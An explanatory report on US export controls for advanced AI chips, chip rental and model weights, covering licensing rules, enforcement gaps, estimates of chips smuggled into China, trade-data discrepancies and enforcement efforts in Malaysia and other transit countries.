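# Enforcement gaps in certification and export controls for AI chips and model access

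## How trade in AI chips and model access is licensed and certified

AI chips are processors built for training or running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs chips such as the H100, H200 and B200 and sells them alone or inside servers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted foreign sales of the most powerful ones, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses.

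BIS has a small budget for the volume of goods it oversees and relies largely on certificates. A certificate can be a license, a permit, or a buyer's statement of who will hold the goods (the end user) and for what purpose (the end use). It can also be a country's or company's status with the regulator. In July 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies gained the right to receive advanced chips in the country without a license. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion (moving goods to a user, place or use that the certificate does not allow).

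Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Advanced chips are classified as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. BIS decides which chips count as advanced largely by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Destinations are sorted into lettered country groups, and group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A license is also required to supply controlled goods to any organization on the Entity List, a BIS blacklist, or advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 31, 2026, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarized in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and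 Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS can still approve an export that requires a license. According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, BIS now presumes approval for two less restricted country groups, D:1 and D:4, and presumes denial for most advanced chips bound for D:5 countries or Macau. It decides case by case on certain lower-performance chips for China.

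These rules are hard to follow. One commenter on BIS's first chip rule warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales out of caution. In its response, BIS (2023) disagreed but simplified the definition of a controlled chip.

### One server's route to a data center

Suppose a data center in Malaysia orders a server built around Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designs the chip, an outside factory makes it, and Nvidia sells it to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The builder mounts it in a server and sells the server to a distributor. There are only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*), and they rarely deal with the final customer. They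 sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world, and one of these supplies the data center. Each sale leaves a purchase order and a commercial invoice, which identify the buyer and seller in that sale but not necessarily anyone further along the chain.

Many servers reach their users through fewer intermediaries. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, in the notes to its fiscal 2026 accounts, lists cloud providers and AI model makers among the company's direct customers, along with distributors and server builders. A customer's address is a poor guide to where chips end up. In the same notes, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

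Shipping a server across a border requires more documents. If it leaves from the United States, the exporter needs a license from BIS or must qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission for a defined class of sales. Shipments to Malaysia have needed a license since November 2026, unless the end user belongs to a US company. The buyer's end-use statement supports the application. Before departure, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details, called the Electronic Export Information, in a government system that returns a transaction number as proof. The filing is not public, but BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read it. The carrier issues an air waybill for air freight or a bill of lading for sea freight, which describes the load and the parties. At the destination, warehouse staff write a receiving report and enter the server in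 an inventory log.

A server shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia needs the same US license, but no US export filing exists for it because it never passes through an American port.

An auditor could pick some chips at random and check all of these documents against the license, following steps that Avellar and Grunewald lay out. BIS already has the legal authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically BIS does so. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, and they expect it to work only against evaders of low to moderate skill.

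License applications and export filings also let BIS add up the chips a customer has received over the years, but they do not show which chips are in a particular data center today. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. One special status, the Data Center Validated End User authorization, required holders to keep such logs and report twice a year, but A&O Shearman lists it among the provisions that BIS revoked in November 2026.

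### Rules that follow the goods

US law binds a reseller in Singapore when it sells chips that fall under the EAR, even if it has never dealt with an American company, because the regulations still apply to the goods after export and through every resale. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) summarizes this rule as "The law follows the good" in guidance from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice to companies and individuals abroad.

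The foreign direct product rule extends U.S. controls to items made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, even if they have never been in the United States. This matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's. In a case from another industry, the German company Bosch settled with BIS in June 2026 over about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software that it had shipped from outside the United States to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a license.

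The US government has broader legal authority over foreign firms than it can enforce in practice. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm by its own decision, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then an extradition. Tracking chips through a foreign company requires access to its records and perhaps a visit. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without formal cooperation between governments.

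Nvidia or a server builder is liable for what happens after a resale only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips. Under the EAR definition that the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement quotes, knowledge of a circumstance covers not only certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. The high-probability wording has been in the EAR since 1996 and matches the standard in the US law against foreign bribery, where it is used against companies that pay bribes through agents.

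If a customer orders far more than its stated business could use, or asks for a configuration that does not suit the declared location, BIS treats this as a red flag, and the seller has a duty to inquire. The seller may not protect itself by staying ignorant, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the servers are for.

So the standard catches sellers who ignore warning signs, but it does much less about honest sellers who see none, and competent smugglers take care not to create any. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes the rules as stricter, saying exporters must trace end users down the supply chain. It also finds gaps in enforcement and recommends stronger and more consistent verification requirements for intermediaries.

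### Chips, rented computing power and models

An AI chip is a physical object with a serial number, but it is hard to recover once sold, so a regulator who wants to keep it from someone has to act before or during the sale. Governments can also try to control two less tangible things: the computing power a customer rents from the chip and the model that runs on it.

Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them, usually by renting them from a data center, so no hardware crosses a border to reach the user. The provider deals with its customer continuously and can cut off the service at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after delivery. For years BIS treated such rental as outside its rules. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity was "not shipping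 or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared able to rent time on them elsewhere. Demand shifted accordingly, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what their economies would predict. In November 2026 BIS began requiring a license for large-scale rental to Chinese companies, while maintaining that its 2023 rule had already barred the practice.

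Control over a model depends on how its developer releases it. If the model stays on the developer's servers and customers use it through a website or programming interface, the developer can decide which customers may use it. But anyone who obtains a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run it without the developer. The weights are stored in files, which are easier to copy than servers are to ship.

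The US government wrote a license requirement for model weights in January 2025. It applied to the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 computational operations, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS never enforced the requirement and removed it in November 2026, so the companies that make American models mostly decide who can access them.

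For a buyer, owning chips, renting them and using a finished model are partial substitutes. A laboratory that cannot buy chips can rent them, and one that can do neither may still get much of what it wants from a finished model. The growth of rental in Southeast Asia suggests that licensing only the hardware will shift some demand to services.

### Two directions of control and two kinds of gap

US chip controls are an export-side scheme, in which the seller refuses any buyer who lacks a certificate. Some other trades use import-side schemes, in which the buyer refuses goods that lack one. For example, under the European Union's deforestation regulation, companies that sell coffee, timber and certain other commodities in the EU must show that these goods do not come from recently cleared land. Avellar and Grunewald liken document checks on chips to the certification behind such rules, in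 which a certifier attests that every company in a supply chain met the standard.

Whether a scheme controls exports or imports affects who has a reason to lie, and about what. Under export controls, the buyer may need to hide its identity, and the seller has to detect this despite wanting the sale. An import-side scheme has to guard against suppliers who misdescribe their goods. The customer demanding the certificate is also the one paying, which gives the supplier some reason to provide it.

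Either scheme can have two kinds of gaps. A coverage gap exists where a market accepts, or lets through, goods without a valid certificate. A verification gap exists where nobody checks whether a certificate's contents are true.

China is the plainest coverage gap on the export side. An AI chip that reaches the country without a US license can still be sold openly there. Chinese law did not forbid buying or selling the restricted chips, according to TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*, which describes a Reuters investigation into servers that reached Chinese universities and research centers through resellers. Buyers do not always hide their purchases. C4ADS lists university tenders and contracts, including one that Minzu University of China awarded for a facial recognition server.

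On the export side, the verification gap lies in the documents used to ship such chips abroad. *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, in The Economist, cites a person familiar with the smuggling who said that goods often pass through several countries and front companies, with doctored export papers and false labels to get them past customs. Sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination, known as transshipment, is also common in lawful trade, which is part of why it hides smuggling well.

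Coffee illustrates both gaps on the import side. If a farmer clears forest to plant coffee and sells the crop in a country that requires no proof of origin, the European rule has a coverage gap. If the farmer instead sells it to Europe under a neighboring farm's papers, and no one compares the declared harvest with the size of the neighbor's fields, there is a verification gap.

Anyone designing a scheme has to treat forged certificates and markets that don't require certificates as separate problems. More inspectors will not help where no certificate is required, and persuading another government to require certificates achieves little if forgers can supply them. A smuggler can also exploit both gaps with a single server, using false papers to get it out of one country and then sending it to another where no certificate is required.

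### US policy since 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. A second rule, issued in October 2023 and effective that November 17, redefined the controlled chips, added destinations and extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, along with the control on model weights. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce this rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).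 Before issuing a replacement, BIS relaxed its policy on China in January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now decide case by case, subject to security conditions, on applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips. BIS issued the replacement on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and imposed controls on large-scale remote access by Chinese companies. This interim final rule already binds exporters and data centers, but BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change it.

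## Measuring how many chips escape the controls

Nobody has a direct count of the AI chips that reach China without a license. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that sellers lose track of chips after a resale or two and that BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers tracing Western chips to Russia had better evidence because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware on the battlefield, whereas nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over a smuggled server.

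Researchers start from known smuggling cases and estimate how much of the trade they represent. A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and later reach a user in China, and researchers can count chips at either point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts at both in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The study covers hardware physically moved into China up to the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Because smugglers have moved several generations of chips, Epoch converts them all into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

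### Adding up the known cases

Epoch listed 12 alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. The smallest involved six chips. Together they total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents. In the Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents), US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The other case involves Megaspeed (about 111,000), a Singaporean cloud company that had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia found in its data centers. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

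Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch reduces the total. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted, since the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that arrived. For Megaspeed, it allows for anything from none to all of the missing chips. It then counts only about 80% of what remains, to account for false or exaggerated reports.

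The last and most important step corrects for smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators and journalists find about 25% of diverted chips, which makes the true total about four times what they found. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch borrowed from estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

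The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Taking the midpoint of each range for Super Micro and Megaspeed gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and counting 80% of that gives about 150,000. The total is then roughly 600,000 if the detection rate is 25%, or 1.5 million if it is 10%. Epoch instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input, and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

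Epoch gives two different 90% ranges for the detection rate it assumes, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The medians are almost identical (25% and 24.5%), so the choice of range hardly changes the central estimate. It does change the low end, which by the same rough arithmetic is about 190,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80% and about 250,000 at 60%.

A single detection rate also fits this trade poorly because two cases dominate it. If huge schemes are easier to spot than small ones, multiplying the whole total by four overstates how many chips went undetected. But one more huge scheme would raise the total a lot, and there may be one. The Information alleged in November 2026 that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips to China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Replacing Epoch's Megaspeed entry with that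 figure would raise the case total to roughly 400,000, if all of the chips arrived by the end of 2025. Reuters could not verify the allegation. It obtained records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, but these do not show that the hardware reached China, as the Greek outlet Dnews reported in *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch's other estimate starts from dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. They are fairly easy to find because they sell openly and need customers. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and made contact with 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to have the chips.

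Grunewald and Fist had already turned such reports into a model, which Epoch largely adopted. They multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Some dealers may run several storefronts or have nothing to sell, and others may not advertise at all, so Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number was between half and double the reported one, or 38 to 150 dealers. They assumed each dealer sells about 200 to 12,000 chips per year. The low end reflects the average across news reports, and the high end reflects dealers with regular large orders.

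Epoch widened the range to between 20 and 200 dealers for 2025, when less reporting was available. It also allowed for larger volumes between April and July. The United States had just restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier rules, and the Financial Times reported that a single dealer sold almost $400 million in hardware during those months. Finally, Epoch assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the trade and scaled up the result to include chips whose users arrange the import themselves.

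The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because multiplying two uncertain numbers compounds the uncertainty. The 2024 figure would range from under 8,000 chips, with the fewest dealers and the smallest sales, to 1.8 million, with the most dealers and the largest sales.

Grunewald and Fist also found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese online platforms. Where sellers disclosed their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing matched those averages, the total would be nearly 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings are likely fake and big buyers tend to negotiate directly with suppliers. The listings are therefore good evidence that a market exists but don't give a reliable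 estimate of its size.

### How far the estimates agree

Epoch combined its two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion cases because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which pulls the median up when the draws are averaged. The low end of the range would mean that most smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or investigation, and the high end would mean that most of China's AI computing power was smuggled.

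There are two other main public estimates. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025 in its analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
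| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

These estimates are close, given how little anyone knows, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch took much of its dealer model from the same pair. All three rely on many of the same news stories.

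Much of the remaining disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate for 2024 as one H100. Epoch reads that estimate as including about a third A100s, which are older and slower, so it converts the total to fewer H100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half the chips were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

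All of these estimates change when a new case appears. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was 11 times as high. They also gave only a one-in-five chance that cloud companies in Southeast Asia were serving as large-scale fronts in 2024 alongside the small dealers, which will look low if the Megaspeed allegations prove true. But they warn that their estimates may also be too high, because they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and so probably underestimated how hard it is.

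ChinaTalk tried to check the smuggling estimate without relying on evidence of smuggling. It added up all the computing power available to China, including rented chips, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated how much China would need to train and run its models and got nearly the same number. This agreement gives some support to the total, but it barely tests the smuggling estimate, which makes up only about 16% of it. ChinaTalk's range for rented computing power alone is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so even a large error in the smuggling estimate could go unnoticed.

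### Comparing two countries' trade records

Trade statistics can also provide evidence of smuggling. A lawful shipment normally appears in the customs records of both the exporting and importing countries. Comparing these records is called mirror statistics, and a large gap between them can mean that someone hid goods at one border and declared them at the other. Smugglers moving chips from Malaysia to China have a reason to do this, because Malaysia has required permits to re-export powerful US chips since 2025, while Chinese law does not forbid buying them.

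In September 2026, Juniewicz applied the method for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling.

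But honest trade can produce gaps too. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, though these add little for goods as expensive as servers. Dealers' markups could matter more, since Epoch reports that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even so, doubling Malaysia's $0.6 billion would leave $2.6 billion unexplained. Goods in transit at the turn of the year matter even less over a two-year period.

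The rules on origin are a more serious problem. Customs offices generally record an import as coming from the country where the goods were made, and an export as going to the last destination the exporter knows of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a company in Hong Kong, which sells it on to Shenzhen. China records an import from Malaysia, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and both records are correct. This could explain a gap of almost any size. The same rule can hide smuggling. If a smuggler sends a Taiwanese server through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declares its origin correctly, China records an import from Taiwan, and the server isn't counted in the $3.8 billion.

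Free zones are areas that a country treats as outside its customs territory, and some countries' trade statistics exclude goods that only pass through these zones. A server that lands at Kuala Lumpur airport and flies on to China might therefore not be counted as a Malaysian export. This could explain the gap, but some of the uncounted shipments may still be illegal. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers in the airport's free zone that had been declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

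The product codes are also crude. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, a story about Taiwanese exports, notes that the international customs heading for computers, 8471, covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive servers. Computer parts have a separate heading. If a Malaysian exporter files a server as parts and the Chinese importer files it as a computer, the two countries' figures for computers will differ even though both countries' trade totals include it.

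An analyst with more detailed records could test most of these explanations:

- If origin rules are responsible, similar gaps should appear for other electronics made in Malaysia, and Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore should be large enough to fill the hole.
- If the codes are responsible, Malaysia should show a surplus of exported parts to match its shortage of exported servers.
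- If the goods are AI servers, their value per unit should be very high. One reported order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, which works out at about $400,000 for a server with eight chips.

Without such tests, Juniewicz is right to say only "consistent with". The gap is too big for freight, markups or timing to explain, but we cannot tell from it how many of the servers contained restricted chips. Mirror statistics also miss smugglers who use false labels at both borders.

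### Searching contracts and shipping records

Individual documents give smaller but more concrete numbers. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) reports six shipments worth $642,060 from a similar search.

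These sums are far smaller than those in the alleged cases. The Super Micro servers alone would be worth nearly 190 times as much as all 50 of the C4ADS shipments. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It counted only chips that a document names, and its procurement search covered about six months. Buyers often bury the chips in large contracts with many products and vendors. In one contract that C4ADS lists, a state institute bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". The method also misses most private companies, which, unlike public universities, do not have to publish tenders. Searches for chip names also miss chips that smugglers have relabeled.

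The counts are therefore best read as a rough minimum. A university contract proves that someone sold a chip inside China, but the chip may have entered legally, because Chinese buyers could stockpile A100s before October 2022. One of the purchases on the C4ADS list was still a tender with no winning bidder. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that chips can also travel from Taiwan to Vietnam for legitimate reasons, since Vietnam has chip-testing facilities. The same article reports that some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, or had suspiciously round values, and that one Hong Kong importer accounted for $8.7 million in a single day in March 2025. That is almost two thirds of the value C4ADS found over three years, so a mistake about that importer would change the total considerably.

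### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has repeatedly denied that smuggling takes place on any such scale. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. He argued that diversion was implausible because the servers are as tall as a wardrobe and very heavy. One system with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, weighs nearly two tons.

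The weight of server racks is a weak argument against smuggling, since freight companies move two-ton loads every day. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that in August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over an alleged scheme to smuggle 74 Blackwell servers into China. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips also turned up in a Shanghai data center, and on November 30, 2026, its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte says it had all the required permits for that delivery, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

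Nvidia's lack of evidence of chip diversion is also less informative because the company could have looked harder. A New York Times investigation, published in The Business Times, found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance.

Nvidia's better argument is that smuggled chips make poor data centers. It told the Financial Times in 2025 that building a data center from smuggled products was a losing proposition, both technically and economically, because Nvidia provides service and support only for authorized products. The Bengali outlet বং-সময় সংবাদ reported the statement in *মার্কিন নিষেধাজ্ঞা সত্ত্বেও চীনে এনভিডিয়া এআই চিপস $ 1 বিলিয়ন বিক্রি হয়েছিল*. ChinaTalk is unsure how well smuggled chips work together in large clusters and considers it an open question how easily engineers outside Nvidia could repair them.

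The estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents measures only the chips' peak speed at arithmetic, so a chip that sits broken for lack of a repair counts as much as one that runs all day. If many smuggled chips are broken, the estimate overstates the computing power that China gained from smuggling, even if it is right about how much hardware got through. However, buyers who pay up to twice the normal price presumably expect the chips to work.

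## Countries that accept uncertified goods or let them pass through

A smuggled server often crosses several countries on its way to China, and any government along the route could in principle stop it. China's government won't, because buying and selling restricted chips is legal there. The other governments may not object to stopping it, but their laws may not require a permit for the server, or their customs officers may never inspect the shipment.

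Countries that accept uncertified chips and countries that let them pass through both create coverage gaps, but the gaps need different remedies. The US controls exist to keep chips from China, so nobody can expect the Chinese government to help enforce them. The designers of the controls have to assume that a chip is lost once it enters China and put every check before that point. Transit countries are more open to persuasion, because they trade with the United States and may want American chips for their own data centers. But they also earn money from freight and warehousing, and many trade heavily with China, which limits how much they will cooperate.

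A country can be both a transit point and a genuine customer. Malaysia leads Southeast Asia in building data centers, so an order from there for thousands of servers is plausible, and many of the servers do stay in the country.

### Malaysia's permits and seizures

In July 2025, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for high-performance AI chips of US origin. The requirement covers transit and transshipment as well as exports, the Associated Press reports. A rule limited to exports might have missed a server that was only transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur.

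Customs officers made two large seizures in 2026, both in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On June 5 they found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The shipping papers listed the servers as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit stop. On October 15 officers found the 30 servers mentioned earlier, worth 49.5 million ringgit. Both shipments were bound for another Asian country, which officials did not name, and a Malaysian company had handled each one.

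Customs suspects that one syndicate was behind both the June and October seizures. It links the group to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The two seizures alone add up to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other cases were small unless the total is well above 100 million.

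Malaysia's permit rule gave customs a legal reason to confiscate the servers, but it did not help officers find them. A permit system depends on shippers declaring that a box contains AI chips, and these shippers declared something else. Once the rule covered AI chips, the smugglers exploited gaps in how Malaysia verifies declarations. Free zones suit them because no duty is due on goods passing through, which removes one reason customs officers inspect ordinary imports.

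Servers falsely declared as components are easy to identify once a box is opened, but it is hard to choose which boxes to open. If a tip led officers to these servers, the seizures are weak evidence of how many a routine inspection would catch. The five cases total roughly $25 million, less than 1% of the $3.2 billion in server trade with China missing from Malaysia's export records for 2024 and 2025, though some of that gap may have an innocent explanation.

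Malaysia also lacks records of the chips it imports. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, 2026. He has asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips, so that customs can record the equipment and monitor whether anyone ships it elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without a record of arrivals, customs cannot tell when a data center's servers have left the country. In 2025 Malaysia investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country and found no evidence of illicit trade, but that finding is weaker because Malaysia had no list of importers to check.

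The government plans to make data centers disclose how many US-controlled chips they import and how much electricity they use. The two figures are more useful together, because a site that reports thousands of chips but draws little power is probably not running them. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Some operators only rent out space and power, so the government may also need reports from their tenants.

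In the meantime, Malaysian officials are relying on instructions to data center operators. They intend to notify 117 approved data center projects of the new US requirements once Washington formally explains them, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. They have also promised to tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve the companies in the region that the United States blacklisted in November. Washington described three of those companies as Malaysian, but Malaysia says only two are, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

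### Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan

Singapore has used its ordinary criminal law to charge three men with defrauding customers about the ultimate destination of AI servers, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. With a fraud charge, Singapore does not have to adopt or interpret US export rules. However, fraud requires a victim, and a seller who knows where the servers are going has not been deceived by the buyer.

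Thailand had fewer measures to point to. When Bloomberg asked about possible US curbs in 2025, the Thai government replied that it was awaiting details. The main US complaint about Thailand also concerns chips that stayed there. In an interview with the Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says, citing the White House, that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. An export permit requirement would not prevent such use, because the servers never left the country.

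Taiwan is a good place to check shipments because smuggling routes often start at its factories, and its customs service may hold the only export record of a server that never entered the United States. Its prosecutors have also brought charges over 74 Blackwell servers. But the first leg of a smuggling route can look entirely lawful. Taiwanese officials have little reason to object when a server leaves for a real company in Malaysia, and the diversion happens later, where they cannot see it.

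### The US license requirement for five countries

The US license requirement of November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers of advanced chips within those countries. BIS justified the requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The five countries had not needed licenses before, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

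BIS decides on applications case by case. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the agency considers US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and how well its government coordinates enforcement with BIS. An honest data center in Thailand could be denied a license because Thai customs is weak. That is hard on the data center, but it gives local companies a reason to press their government for better enforcement, an incentive that American officials could not easily create by asking.

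Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the exporter reports each month on what it shipped. The reports must identify:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its computing power and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The exemption probably covers a large share of the chips, because most of the biggest cloud providers in Malaysia are Western. It spares BIS from processing licenses for companies it can already reach through US courts. But a company based in the US can still divert chips. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China from a company in El Monte, California, through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. Reports are also due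 only on the first business day of the following month, so a server shipped early in the month could be gone for weeks before BIS learns of it, which makes the reports more useful for tracing chips than for preventing diversion.

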